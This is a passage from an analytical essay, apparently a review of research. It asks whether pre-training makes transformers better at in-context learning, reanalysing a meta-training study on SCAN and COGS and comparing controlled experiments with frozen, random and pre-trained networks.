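| Small transformer from scratch, ordinary training | 21.8 ± 3 | 25.6 ± 2 | 19.7 ± 2 | 51.9 ± 4 |
| Small transformer from scratch, meta-trained | 71.2 ± 7 | 74.8 ± 9 | 50.7 ± 7 | 75.7 ± 1 |
| GPT-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 42.8 ± 15 | 49.6 ± 16 | 39.6 ± 2 | 81.0 ± 0 |
| GPT-2, meta-trained | 84.7 ± 3 | 71.5 ± 10 | 69.1 ± 7 | 82.4 ± 0 |

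The second row combines two versions of the small transformer. The MCD1 and MCD2 figures come from training with label shuffling, and the MCD3 and COGS figures from training without it, because Han and Padó took the better result from Experiment 1 in each case.

Pre-training helped under ordinary training, where GPT-2 scored 20 to 29 points higher than the small transformer on all four datasets. Meta-training improved GPT-2 on all four as well. After both models were meta-trained, GPT-2 was ahead on MCD1, MCD3 and COGS. On MCD2 the small transformer averaged 74.8% against GPT-2's 71.5%, but with standard deviations of 9 and 10 points, that difference means little.

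On SCAN, the type of training mattered more than pre-training. The small meta-trained transformer outscored ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2 on every split, by 28 points on MCD1, 25 on MCD2 and 11 on MCD3, although it had a fifth of the parameters and had not been trained on ordinary text. Fine-tuned GPT-2's scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations over five runs of 15 points on MCD1 and 16 on MCD2.

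COGS shows the opposite pattern. GPT-2 reached 81.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, more than the small transformer reached with meta-training, and meta-training raised GPT-2's score by only 1.4 points. COGS sentences are plain English, and GPT-2 must have read many sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject. Moisio and colleagues cite work by Jabbar and colleagues (2025) in which pre-trained language models had no trouble with this part of COGS for that reason. GPT-2's high score could come from knowing English, with little or no contribution from the demonstrations.

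Han and Padó inferred from the table that pre-trained models can also benefit from meta-training. GPT-2 outperforms the meta-trained small transformer in three of four settings. It also gains less from meta-training than the small transformer does, and they attributed this smaller gain to its pre-training. From these results, they concluded that pre-training gives a prior "more conducive to in-context learning".

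They did not explain how a smaller gain supports that conclusion. They presumably meant that pre-training had already taught GPT-2 part of what meta-training teaches, although in the two-by-two design we would expect a larger gain. They also did not say which sense of "prior" they meant. Their introduction refers to the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, but Experiment 5 measures only accuracy after training, and its results would fit a favourable starting point in the weights equally well.

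Han and Padó considered their results relevant to the pre-trained language models in wide use at the time. But they noted that the study has no theoretical guarantees and relies on synthetic benchmarks, that there may be exceptions to what they observed, and that the method's value for larger, real-world datasets is uncertain.

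## Does the GPT-2 comparison isolate the effect of pre-training?

Han and Padó meta-trained GPT-2 without label shuffling, but on MCD1 and MCD2 they compare it with a small transformer trained with shuffling. If we instead use the small transformer's scores without shuffling, 60.4% and 53.3%, GPT-2 scores higher in all four settings, by 24.3, 18.2, 18.4 and 6.7 points.

The two networks still had prompts of different lengths, but this favours the small transformer. On MCD3 the small transformer did best with 50 pairs per training sequence, which gave it 49 demonstrations at test time, while GPT-2 never had more than 24. The like-for-like comparison therefore makes pre-training look more useful than the published table does, but it doesn't show what kind of help pre-training gave.

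### GPT-2's lead with and without demonstrations

The two-by-two design addresses this through the interaction, which is GPT-2's gain from meta-training minus the small transformer's. The table uses only runs without label shuffling. The standard errors are rough estimates from the published spread between runs. Each average covers five runs on SCAN and three on COGS.

| Percentage points | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | COGS |
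|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer's gain from meta-training | 38.6 | 27.7 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| GPT-2's gain from meta-training | 41.9 | 21.9 | 29.5 | 1.4 |
| Interaction | +3.3 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −22.4 |
| Standard error of the interaction | 9.1 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2's lead after ordinary training | 21.0 | 24.0 | 19.9 | 29.1 |
| GPT-2's lead after meta-training | 24.3 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 6.7 |

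Han and Padó wrote that pre-training reduced the gain from meta-training. On SCAN, most of that reduction came from the shuffled runs. Without them, meta-training raises the small transformer's score by an average of 32.4 points and GPT-2's by 31.1.

The last two rows weaken their conclusion more. Ordinary training uses no demonstrations, in training or at test time, so skill at learning from them cannot explain GPT-2's lead in those rows. Yet that lead averages 21.6 points on SCAN, compared with 20.3 after meta-training. On COGS, it is more than four times as large without demonstrations as with them. A general head start is enough to explain these results.

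The smaller gain on COGS doesn't support a prior for in-context learning either. The baseline had no demonstrations, so even if GPT-2 had already learned to use them in pre-training, that could not have raised its baseline score.

Other experiments show that pre-training can produce leads of this size without demonstrations. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, trained Google's T5-base on SCAN and COGS from both pre-trained and random weights. The pre-trained version averaged 65.2% over seven SCAN splits, against 43.3% from scratch. On COGS, it scored 83.3%, against 32.3% from scratch. The advantage did not require pre-training on English. A network pre-trained only to translate German into French scored 83.4% on COGS, against 62.7% for the same architecture trained from scratch.

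Orhan did not test SCAN's MCD splits. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) did in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, using a smaller model, T5-small. Pre-training raised its accuracy from 0.2% to 9.5% on MCD1, from 1.7% to 2.4% on MCD2 and from 0.9% to 8.8% on MCD3. These scores are low partly because Furrer and colleagues kept SCAN's original long outputs, so the scores are weak evidence of how large the effect should be in Han and Padó's notation.

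### Could the numbers hide a real prior?

A defender of Han and Padó could reply that the interaction is a poor test for such a prior here. On SCAN the main problem is noise, especially in GPT-2's scores after ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over the three splits, the interaction is −1.3 points with a standard error of about 4.4. The data are therefore compatible both with a prior that adds several points to GPT-2's gain and with no such prior.

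COGS is the only setting where the interaction is clearly different from zero, but GPT-2 may have had almost no room to improve there. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, split COGS into its 21 types of test sentence. Eighteen types put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it had not appeared before, and the other three require a new structure. Fine-tuned T5 got 97% right on the first 18 types but 0%, 0% and 9% on the three structural types, for a total of 83%. A model that gets all of the first 18 types right and all three structural types wrong would score 18/21, or 85.7%.

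Other general-purpose models get stuck at about the same level. The models Orhan tested after pre-training on human languages or program code all scored between 82.6% and 84.6% on COGS, although they ranged from about 74 million to 3 billion parameters. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-style networks with up to 374 million parameters also failed systematically on new structures. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts) describes one COGS task on which no current model makes any progress. Parsers with built-in linguistic structure, which GPT-2 lacks, do reach 98% or 99%.

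GPT-2 started at 81.0%, so a ceiling of 85.7% would leave it 4.7 points to gain. Meta-training closed 30% of that gap for GPT-2 and 70% of the corresponding gap for the small transformer. If the practical ceiling is 83%, as it was for T5, the figures become 70% for GPT-2 and 77% for the small transformer. This small change in the assumed ceiling removes most of the difference between the models, so the large negative interaction on COGS is weak evidence against a prior.

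The ceiling also casts doubt on the idea that GPT-2 did well on COGS because its pre-training data included sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject. T5's data must have included many such sentences too, yet Yao and Koller found that it got none of the COGS sentences of this type right. GPT-2's total would fit the same pattern of success with words and failure with structures, but Han and Padó did not publish separate scores for the 21 types.

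The defender can also point out that the same gain in accuracy can reflect different amounts of learning, because an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A SCAN answer in the short notation averages about 12 tokens. If errors were independent, a network with 95% accuracy per token would get 54% of 12-token answers right, and one with 98% would get 78%.

Another way to compare the gains is by odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Meta-training multiplied the small transformer's odds by 5.5 on MCD1, 3.3 on MCD2 and 4.2 on MCD3. For GPT-2 the factors were 7.4, 2.5 and 3.4. GPT-2 still gains more on MCD1 and less on the other two, so using odds does not show a consistent advantage for GPT-2 on SCAN, though it does not rule one out.

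### Differences other than pre-training

So far the calculation has treated pre-training as the only difference between the two networks. In fact there were several.

| | Small transformer | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25.2 million | about 124 million |
| Layers | 8 | 12 |
| Vocabulary | 30 tokens for SCAN, 871 for COGS | about 50,000 words and word fragments |
| Position encoding | Fixed mathematical pattern | Learned in pre-training |
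| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

A larger network can do worse than a smaller one on small datasets. Orhan trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 from scratch and got 3.3% on SCAN and 15.5% on COGS, well below the smaller T5-base. A randomly initialised network of GPT-2's size might likewise have scored below Han and Padó's small transformer. In that case their comparison would understate the benefit of pre-training.

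Depth probably matters less. Petty and colleagues varied the number of layers, making deeper networks narrower to keep the parameter count fixed. Accuracy on COGS improved up to four to six layers and then stayed about the same. Both networks here are deeper than that, although Petty and colleagues pre-trained all their models and did not test SCAN.

How a model splits text into tokens can affect its scores for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, found that some models produced correct answers with slightly different spacing, which exact matching would count as wrong, so they standardised the outputs before scoring them. GPT-2 also has to produce an action name such as RTURN as several tokens, while the small transformer has a single token for it.

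Han and Padó did not systematically tune the learning rates, so GPT-2's erratic results after ordinary fine-tuning may reflect poor settings. Better learning rates could raise that baseline and shrink GPT-2's gain from meta-training, or they could raise the meta-trained score as well.

Some of GPT-2's lead could also come from starting with weights of a more suitable scale. Han and Padó drew the small transformer's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, from a standard normal distribution, which is the software's default. Orhan cites work by Csordás and colleagues in which simple changes, including a different embedding scale, greatly improved compositional generalisation in networks trained from scratch.

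The most serious omission is that Han and Padó did not train GPT-2's own architecture from random weights as a control. Without that control, their comparison can't show how much of GPT-2's lead comes from pre-training and how much from the other differences between the models. A separate test of a frozen GPT-2 does include such a control.

Han and Padó also did not vary the number of demonstrations for GPT-2, so it is unclear how much the meta-trained version used them. Like the small transformers trained without shuffling, it may have learned little from new kinds of combination in the prompt. They mention that meta-trained networks usually took around 10,000 steps to converge on SCAN, but they give no separate figure for GPT-2 and no accuracy at intermediate steps.

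### A decisive experiment

A better test would use GPT-2's architecture, tokeniser and position encoding throughout, and vary only the starting weights and whether the network can attend to earlier examples. Every network would train on the same sequences of 25 pairs, but in half of the runs a mask would block attention between pairs. This is a closer control than training on single examples, because the data, their order and their positions stay the same.

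| Starting weights | Earlier pairs hidden | Earlier pairs visible |
|---|---|---|
| Random, usual scale | What this architecture learns without demonstrations | What it learns from meta-training alone |
| Random, scale matched to GPT-2 | Any general benefit of weight scale | Any added benefit of weight scale for in-context learning |
| Pre-trained GPT-2 | The general head start from pre-training | That head start plus any prior for in-context learning |

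The middle row is included because the effect of weight scale can be mistaken for the effect of learned knowledge. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, pre-trained image networks to memorise random labels, then measured how quickly they memorised a new set. Keeping only the final layer's pre-trained weights sped up memorisation of the new set. But those weights had grown to about 24 times their initial size, and rescaling them to that initial size removed the whole benefit. The benefit from the earlier, convolutional layers remained after the same rescaling, so scale explains only part of the speed-up.

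An experimenter can build this control by drawing random weights for each layer with the same mean and variance as that layer's pre-trained weights. *Transfusion* (2019) describes the method for medical imaging, where it made training converge significantly faster than ordinary random initialization did. If it worked as well as real pre-training in the GPT-2 comparison, knowledge of language would not explain GPT-2's advantage.

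As in the two-by-two design, a prior for in-context learning would give GPT-2 a larger lead when earlier pairs are visible than when they are not. The extra lead should be greatest after the first few demonstrations and shrink as more arrive, because evidence gradually outweighs a prior. The experimenter should therefore test each network with 0 to 24 demonstrations, and repeat the tests at many points during training to see whether the random-start networks eventually catch up.

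The visible column needs a second version with label shuffling for all three kinds of starting weights, because rising accuracy would then be much better evidence of learning from the prompt. The experimenter should also record the probability each network gives to the correct answer, which shows progress that exact matching misses.

COGS should also use invented words. Its test depends on "hedgehog" being new to the model as an object, but GPT-2 has almost certainly read such sentences, while a randomly initialized network has not. Invented words would be new to both. Sun and colleagues found that careful control of such words made benchmarks agree more about which models were best.

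Testing on one dataset would not be enough, because the ranking of models can change with the dataset and how it is split. Sun and colleagues ranked six kinds of model on 18 ways of splitting four datasets, including SCAN and COGS. The rankings from two different splits had an average correlation of only 0.22. Even repeated runs on the same split gave a correlation of 0.76, where perfectly stable results would give 1.

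The experiment would also need many more runs than Han and Padó's five. The typical standard deviation in their SCAN results is about 8.5 points. With that much spread, five runs per cell would estimate the interaction with a standard error of 7.6 points, and reducing it to 2.5 would take about 46 runs per cell. Better tuning might reduce the spread, and each cell should have its own learning-rate search, with the same budget. Some variation would probably remain, since Kim and Linzen reported in *COGS* (2020) that networks differing only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

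Repeatedly fine-tuning one GPT-2 checkpoint cannot show how much results vary from one pre-training run to another. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pre-training runs at each of five model sizes, so an experimenter could repeat the whole grid with those models, pairing each with randomly initialized copies of the same architecture.

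## What do better-controlled comparisons show?

*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) includes the kind of control missing from Han and Padó's experiment, which came a year later. The researchers gave GPT-2 and a randomly initialized transformer of identical architecture the same meta-training on strings of zeros and ones, where knowing English doesn't help. But they froze almost all the weights in both networks, so the experiment tests what pre-training leaves in the weights and provides little evidence about how those weights respond to further training.

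### A frozen GPT-2 on logical rules

For each sequence in the main task, Bhattamishra and colleagues drew a new conjunction over 28 bits, such as "bit 2 is 1, bit 6 is 0 and bit 7 is 1". An input gets the label 1 if it meets every condition and 0 otherwise. The network read up to 69 labelled inputs and then had to label one more. There are over 22 trillion such rules, so a test rule had almost certainly never appeared in training.

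This fills in half of the two-by-two design with no extra experiments. Without demonstrations, no network can do much better than always giving the more common label, which is right 69.9% of the time. Pre-trained and random networks perform equally well in that condition, so if one does better with demonstrations, the difference must come from how the networks use them.

The nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the label of the most similar earlier input, labels the last input correctly 81.3% of the time. It makes mistakes because it gives all 28 bits equal weight, although only a few matter. A method designed for conjunctions can do better by starting with all 56 possible conditions and eliminating any that an input labelled 1 fails to meet. Small transformers trained from scratch on conjunctions, with all their weights trainable, reached 100%.

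The frozen test used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with its vocabulary removed. A small trainable network turned each 28-bit input into a single vector of the kind GPT-2 normally receives for a token, and another turned GPT-2's final vector into a label. Meta-training changed only these two networks. The random transformer had the same two networks and training.

Frozen GPT-2 did somewhat better than nearest neighbour on conjunctions and much better than the random transformer, but stayed well short of 100%. Because its results were close to those of nearest neighbour, Bhattamishra and colleagues built a second task to test whether it was using something like that method. Each sequence had 100 inputs. The first 20 had random labels, and each of the other 80 had the label of its nearest earlier neighbour. For example, if the earlier inputs were "1101 → 1, 0010 → 0", the input 1100 would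 get the label 1, because it most resembles 1101. Frozen GPT-2 was almost perfect on those 80 labels, while the random transformer did little better than chance.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also looked for the parts of GPT-2 responsible. They examined its attention heads, the components of a transformer that let the computation at one position use information from particular earlier positions. They measured each head's average attention to the label of the nearest earlier input, and counted it as a nearest-neighbour head if that average exceeded 0.5. They consistently found 8 to 10 such heads. These resemble induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Nearest-neighbour heads do the same when the earlier input is only similar to the current one.

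Meta-training did not change GPT-2's own weights, so Bhattamishra and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 must have learned these mechanisms from text. I would qualify their wording, because the trained input network determines which vectors the heads compare and so may be partly responsible for making similar inputs look similar.

The mechanisms were also hard to use without the new input layer. When given the same kind of problem as an ordinary text prompt, with each bit as a separate token, GPT-2 failed even on five-bit inputs. The larger models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B matched or beat nearest neighbour on inputs of up to seven bits, and GPT-4 slightly beat it at 15 bits. So pre-training gave GPT-2 a useful component but did not enable it to learn these rules from a plain text prompt.

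The from-scratch transformers that reached 100% had at most 16 layers and were far smaller than GPT-2 XL. Training on conjunctions adjusted all their weights, which could give them a prior that every rule is a conjunction. Frozen GPT-2 seems to have relied on a more general prior, roughly that similar inputs have similar labels, which is reasonable when the task is unknown but inefficient when it is known.

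### Are frozen random weights a fair baseline?

A random transformer can be a stronger baseline than it may seem, even when its main weights are frozen. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle layers of randomly initialised transformers and trained only the input embeddings and the output layer, much as in the GPT-2 experiment. One task was a simple form of in-context recall. After "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the network should answer 2. A random transformer with two layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers got 100% right. It did equally well on modular addition, ten-digit addition and checking whether brackets balance.

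The random networks' success depended on their width. With vectors of only 16 numbers, their accuracy on the recall task fell to 7.5%, although a fully trained network of that width managed only 12%. Zhong and Andreas explain the successes by what they call subspace selection. A wide random network performs many arbitrary computations on different combinations of its inputs, and training the embeddings steers the data towards a combination on which the network happens to perform the right computation. This works when the task needs few dimensions. A random transformer of width 128 memorised only 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5%. In modelling simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 was only about as good as a fully trained one of width 32.

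There is related evidence from language models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* is mainly about training that gives no credit for repeated text, but

 the 2025 paper also reports a test of untrained attention heads. Its researchers took the output of an early layer in a partly trained model and fed it into the later layers of the same model as they were before training. Some of the untrained heads then began to attend to the right earlier tokens, and those heads were among the five strongest at such matching once training was complete. A tendency to match may therefore be present from the start, with training making it stronger and supplying it with usable inputs.

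The random GPT-2 failed even though other random networks can do recall. It was wider than the networks that succeeded, but also much deeper, with 48 layers instead of two. Depth may hurt when the layers are random and fixed, since each one scrambles the signal further. Zhong and Andreas found that their two-layer random networks modelled stories better than their four-layer ones. GPT-2's task was also harder, because it had to find the most similar of many bit strings rather than an identical marker. Zhong and Andreas could also train a separate vector for every marker.

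In this comparison, pre-training made GPT-2's weights much more useful for in-context learning than the random weights of an equally deep network. The result leaves open whether text is the only source of such a mechanism and whether a shallower random network would have failed.

A recent experiment with a larger model shows how easily a random baseline can be too weak. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, froze six of the 60 layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B and trained small attachments around them. An attention head scores each earlier position by multiplying two lists of numbers pairwise and adding up the products. With random weights, longer lists give larger scores, so most transformers divide by the square root of the list's length, but Gemma 4 does not. In a randomly initialised copy, the scores are so large that almost all of a head's attention goes to one arbitrary position, which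 makes the copy a very weak baseline.

Bektursun therefore built another control, with six random layers of the same width and the usual scaling. The table shows the share of bits each network got wrong on sequences of length 30. The last column is for a two-layer transformer with about 6 million parameters, trained from scratch.

| Task | Frozen random layers | Frozen Gemma layers | Small transformer from scratch |
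|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | – | 5% | 44% |
| Copying | 28–31% | 18% | 7% |
| Binary addition | 38% | 21% | – |
| Rule 90, a cellular automaton | 47–49% | 25% | 16% |
| Matching brackets | – | 2.7% | 0.1% |

Pre-trained layers beat random ones on all three tasks where both have a score, even with the fairer scaling. However, copying, addition and Rule 90 use the same rule in every sequence, so they test whether a network can carry out a fixed procedure more than whether it can learn a new one. Associative recall is closer to in-context learning because the pairings change each time, but the table has no score for random layers on that task.

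Gemma's large lead over the from-scratch transformer on recall may also be due more to the small model's training set-up than to its lack of pre-training. Bektursun tried two learning rates, and the small transformer learned to recall from sequences of length 4 but was at chance from length 8 onwards. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer transformers from scratch to 100% on their own version of recall, with up to 30 pairs. The tasks are not identical, but their result shows that a small transformer can learn this kind of lookup.

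### Learning a new word from four sentences

Bit strings make a clean test, but they are far from what people use language models for. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to ordinary language, working out how to use an unfamiliar word. Their method, Minnow, collects five sentences that contain the same word and replaces the word with a placeholder, as in "Susie learned to [new-token] last winter". The network reads the sentences as one sequence and learns to predict each next token. Because every new word gets the same placeholder, the network cannot store a meaning for it and has to infer the meaning from the earlier sentences.

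Wang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on two small English datasets. One had 5.8 million tokens of speech to children from the CHILDES archive. The other had 7.8 million tokens from BabyLM-10M, which also includes children's books, adult conversation and Wikipedia. Each is of the same order of magnitude as the amount of language a child hears in a year. At most about a third of the tokens were in word-learning sequences. The rest were in ordinary sentences for next-token prediction, mixed in throughout training.

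The main test used words that the networks trained from scratch had never seen. The model received four example sentences for each of four words. It then had to match another sentence, with its word hidden, to one of the four words. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to that sentence after each set of examples, and took the word whose examples gave the highest probability as the model's answer.

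They compared these networks with Meta's Llama-3 8B, which was pre-trained on far more text. They gave the unmodified Llama sentences with the made-up word "dax" in place of the placeholder. They also adapted Llama with Minnow, and ran it on sentences with the new word deleted. The final column below shows a separate test, described later.

| Model | CHILDES, four words | BabyLM, four words | Word class, two words |
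|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Trained from scratch with Minnow | 72% | 77% | 77% |
| Llama-3 8B, new word deleted | 58% | 70% | – |
| Llama-3 8B, unmodified | 71% | 78% | 64% |
| Llama-3 8B, adapted with Minnow | 79% | 87% | 83% |

A network with about 100 million parameters, trained on a tiny fraction of the text Llama was trained on, thus matched unmodified Llama. After adaptation, Llama scored 7 points higher than the small network on CHILDES and 9 points higher on BabyLM.

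To get the adapted result, Wang and colleagues trained only the embeddings of two special tokens, the placeholder and the separator between sentences. Each token has one input and one output vector of 4,096 numbers, for a total of 16,384, or about two in every million of Llama's parameters. The same vectors are used for every new word, so they cannot contain the meanings of the test words. They also cannot add or alter attention heads. At most, they can signal to the existing layers that a word is unknown or that another sentence with the same word comes next. The existing layers must therefore already have been able to combine the clues from four sentences.

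Part of the gain may come from using a neutral placeholder instead of a made-up word. "Susie goes dax in the winter" is odd English because "dax" lacks the "-ing" ending of "skiing", and Llama may also associate made-up words with particular meanings. When asked to define words presented as "wug", an instruction-tuned version of Llama sometimes answered that it was a type of bird, apparently because "wug" appears in a well-known language test. If so, the unmodified model had more ability than its score showed.

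With the new word deleted, Llama still scored 58% on CHILDES and 70% on BabyLM, just by matching sentences on related topics, such as skiing and snow. Including "dax" added 13 and 8 points, and adaptation raised those margins to 21 and 16. The from-scratch networks have no such baseline, so much of their 72% and 77% may also come from matching topics.

The word-class test removes that shortcut. It gives the model one sentence for each of two new words, such as a noun in "A [new-token] needs two people" and a verb in "She [new-token] at the group". The model then has to pick which word fits in an unrelated sentence. The network trained from scratch on BabyLM beat unmodified Llama by 13 points, and adapted Llama beat that network by 6 points.

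The from-scratch network was better than adapted Llama at telling nouns, verbs and adjectives apart, except on pairs that included adverbs. But its test may have been easier, because its vocabulary was small and many words in the test sentences were replaced with a single "unknown" symbol.

Several other differences make Minnow a poor measure of the effect of pre-training alone. Llama may have already learned the test words, which include "hittites" and "cellars", during pre-training. It could then score higher by identifying a word from its context instead of learning it. The from-scratch networks had trained on text from the same collection as the test and were tested with a placeholder they had seen in training, while unmodified Llama had neither advantage. Llama is also about 80 to 90 times as large as those networks.

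These networks were trained from scratch, but they learned English while learning how to learn new words. Their success shows that a model can need little exposure to language when its training includes practice at the task itself, but not that it can do without that exposure. Wang and colleagues based their network on Pythia-160M, whose pre-trained weights are public, so they could easily have come close to the missing comparison by meta-training those weights as well as random ones.

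### The same network with and without earlier text

One of these studies froze the networks, and the other compared networks of very different sizes. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, avoided both problems by matching the architecture and letting every weight change, but they measured ordinary next-word prediction, not learning from demonstrations. They trained 127-million-parameter transformers on up to 100 million words, then discarded the tokeniser, the embeddings and the output layer, so only the layers in between could carry anything over. They then trained the result on new English text and compared it with a network of the same architecture that started from random weights.

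After 10 million words, the best network with earlier English training had 45% lower perplexity than the random one. Earlier training on German or Turkish lowered it by 35% and 37%, so most of the benefit cannot have come from knowledge of English.

Fittschen and colleagues traced the benefit of pre-training mainly to an induction circuit. In the sequence "a b c a b", one attention head records at c's position that b came before it. At the second b, a later head attends to that position and predicts c. The researchers copied two heads of the first kind and four of the second, along with the network's first layer, into an otherwise random network. After training on 30 million words, this transplant gave 79% of the full benefit, compared with 37% for the first layer and six randomly chosen heads. When they instead kept the pre-trained network and replaced only the circuit with random weights,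 6% of the benefit remained.

They then built the circuit by hand, using measurements from the pre-trained network but none of its weights. The hand-built network's perplexity after 30 million words was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the pre-trained network and 88.4 for the random one. They kept the new weights at the scale of ordinary random initialisation, so a more favourable weight scale cannot explain the result. This resolves the concern about scale in Han and Padó's comparison for next-word prediction.

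The benefit faded as the random network formed its own induction heads, after roughly 15 to 30 million words. The lead was 45% at 10 million words, 21% at 30 million and less than 1% at 300 million. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) reports a similar dependence on the amount of training in a direct test of in-context learning. The test used GPT-2's architecture, pre-trained on synthetic linear problems instead of text. When the problems then changed, the pre-trained network did better than a randomly initialised one if there was little new data to train on, but worse if there was plenty.

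## Does pre-training only speed up learning, or does it raise the ceiling?

In Fittschen and colleagues' experiment, the random network eventually almost caught up with the pre-trained one. In other experiments, the random network stopped improving while still behind, which suggests that pre-training also raises the limit on what a network can learn. Of the three meanings of "easier", the first result fits needing less training, and the second fits reaching higher final accuracy.

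Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, use a measure that separates the two. Let L_P(d) and L_R(d) be the losses of the pre-trained and random starts after training on d tokens. For a given loss ℓ, the saving is

D(ℓ) = L_R⁻¹(ℓ) − L_P⁻¹(ℓ)

Let D(ℓ) be the number of extra tokens a randomly initialized network needs, compared with a pre-trained one, to reach loss ℓ. If pre-training only speeds up learning, D(ℓ) is finite for every loss the pre-trained network reaches. If it raises the ceiling, the randomly initialized network levels off at a higher loss, and D(ℓ) is infinite below that level. An experiment can't show that D(ℓ) is infinite, only that the randomly initialized network had not reached ℓ by the end of training.

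### Plateaus that look like ceilings

The stopping point matters because networks that learn in context often make no visible progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) studied these plateaus by training transformers from scratch on the kind of problem Garg and colleagues had used. One task was sparse parity, in which each input is a list of ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. The network has to work out which two from the demonstrations.

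After a million training steps on sparse parity alone, the network was still on the plateau. When Kim and colleagues added a second task, the network escaped after 26,500 steps on average, even though only half of each batch was sparse parity. With six tasks, it took 2,300 steps. Someone who had run only the first experiment could have mistaken the plateau for a limit on what the network can learn.

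Kim and colleagues found that networks on the plateau gave the best answer possible without using the demonstrations to identify the function. When trained on several tasks, a network could use the demonstrations to identify the type of function, such as linear or quadratic, but not the specific function.

Starting from the weights of a network that had just escaped the plateau on one task usually shortened the plateau on another. But a network trained to look up a repeated item, which is what an induction head does, gained no significant advantage. Induction heads accounted for most of the benefit in Fittschen and colleagues' next-word experiment, so a component that helps with one kind of problem may do little for another.

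Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, traced the plateau to attention. They trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sums of neighbouring pairs, modulo 17. While the loss barely changed, the network's attention was already shifting towards the right positions. When they gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings from a finished run, the plateau disappeared. The embeddings alone did not remove it.

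Embeddings get more of the credit from Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. A pseudorandom generator produces numbers that look random but follow a fixed rule. The generators in this study update a hidden state by

sᵢ = (a·sᵢ₋₁ + c) mod m

and output a scrambled part of it. The transformer reads the outputs so far and predicts the next one. At test time a and c take values that never occurred in training, so the network has to infer the pattern from the prompt. This makes the task close to learning from demonstrations, although the prompt is one continuous sequence instead of separate input-output pairs. The pre-training, however, used a smaller version of the same puzzle and no language.

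With m = 2²⁰, a randomly initialized network still predicted the 640th number with only 4% accuracy after 75,000 training steps (guessing would give about 0.1%). A network that had first learned the m = 2¹⁸ version skipped this plateau. It reached 97% accuracy when a small share of the easier sequences was mixed in early in training.

Results on the 2¹⁸ version suggest that the randomly initialized model's failure does not reflect a ceiling. Randomly initialized models also stalled for a long time on this version when they trained only on the target sequences. But when Tao and Barkeshli drew 1% of the initial training sequences from an even easier version and gradually reduced that share to zero, a randomly initialized model reached 99% accuracy on the 512th number within 50,000 steps. This slight change to the training data provided much of the benefit of pre-training.

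Their evidence for the role of embeddings comes from tracking how the weights changed. In a three-layer network, the embeddings settled before the deeper layers, and when the network started from pre-trained weights, they were usable almost immediately. But the deeper layers were pre-trained too, so this comparison cannot isolate the embeddings' contribution. Gopalani and Hu tested the parts separately, on a simpler task, and found little benefit from embeddings. Fittschen and colleagues discarded the embeddings, so embeddings also cannot explain the benefit of earlier training on text in their experiment.

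### Two opposite results on time series

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, to forecast time series, starting from either pre-trained or random weights. The network reads 512 past values, each rounded to one of 1,024 levels, and predicts what comes next. The prompt contains no demonstrations, but the network must pick up each series' trend and rhythm from the context, so the task only loosely resembles in-context learning.

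The table shows the forecasting error after 128 training steps, measured by CRPS, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual value. Lower is better. "Adapters" are small trainable additions to attention layers whose original weights stay frozen.

| Trainable parts | Next value, pre-trained | Next value, random | 64 values, pre-trained | 64 values, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
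| All weights | 49.5 | 151.8 | 119.0 | 168.9 |
| Adapters only | 20.1 | 154.5 | 137.2 | 171.4 |
| Adapters, input and output layers | 22.5 | 50.7 | 138.8 | 137.9 |
| Input and output layers only | 59.6 | 111.6 | 141.5 | 141.3 |

The most striking gap, an error of 20.1 for the pre-trained network against 154.5 for the random one, is not a fair comparison, because almost all of the random network's weights were frozen at their random values. When all weights were trainable, starting from random weights gave about three times the error of starting from pre-trained ones. For forecasts of 64 values, two of the four comparisons show practically no difference.

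Step 128 is also very early in training. Each network had processed only about 16,000 stretches of data by then, and even the best pre-trained one predicted the next value less accurately than ARIMA, a classical statistical method that scored 11.9. A randomly initialized network with all weights trainable needed roughly two to seven times as many steps to match the pre-trained networks, depending on which parts of the pre-trained networks were trainable. Roger and colleagues write in their main text that pre-trained networks reach lower error, but their appendix reports similar errors for pre-trained and randomly initialized networks by step 4,096 in all four conditions. They used one random seed, so small differences at the end would mean little.

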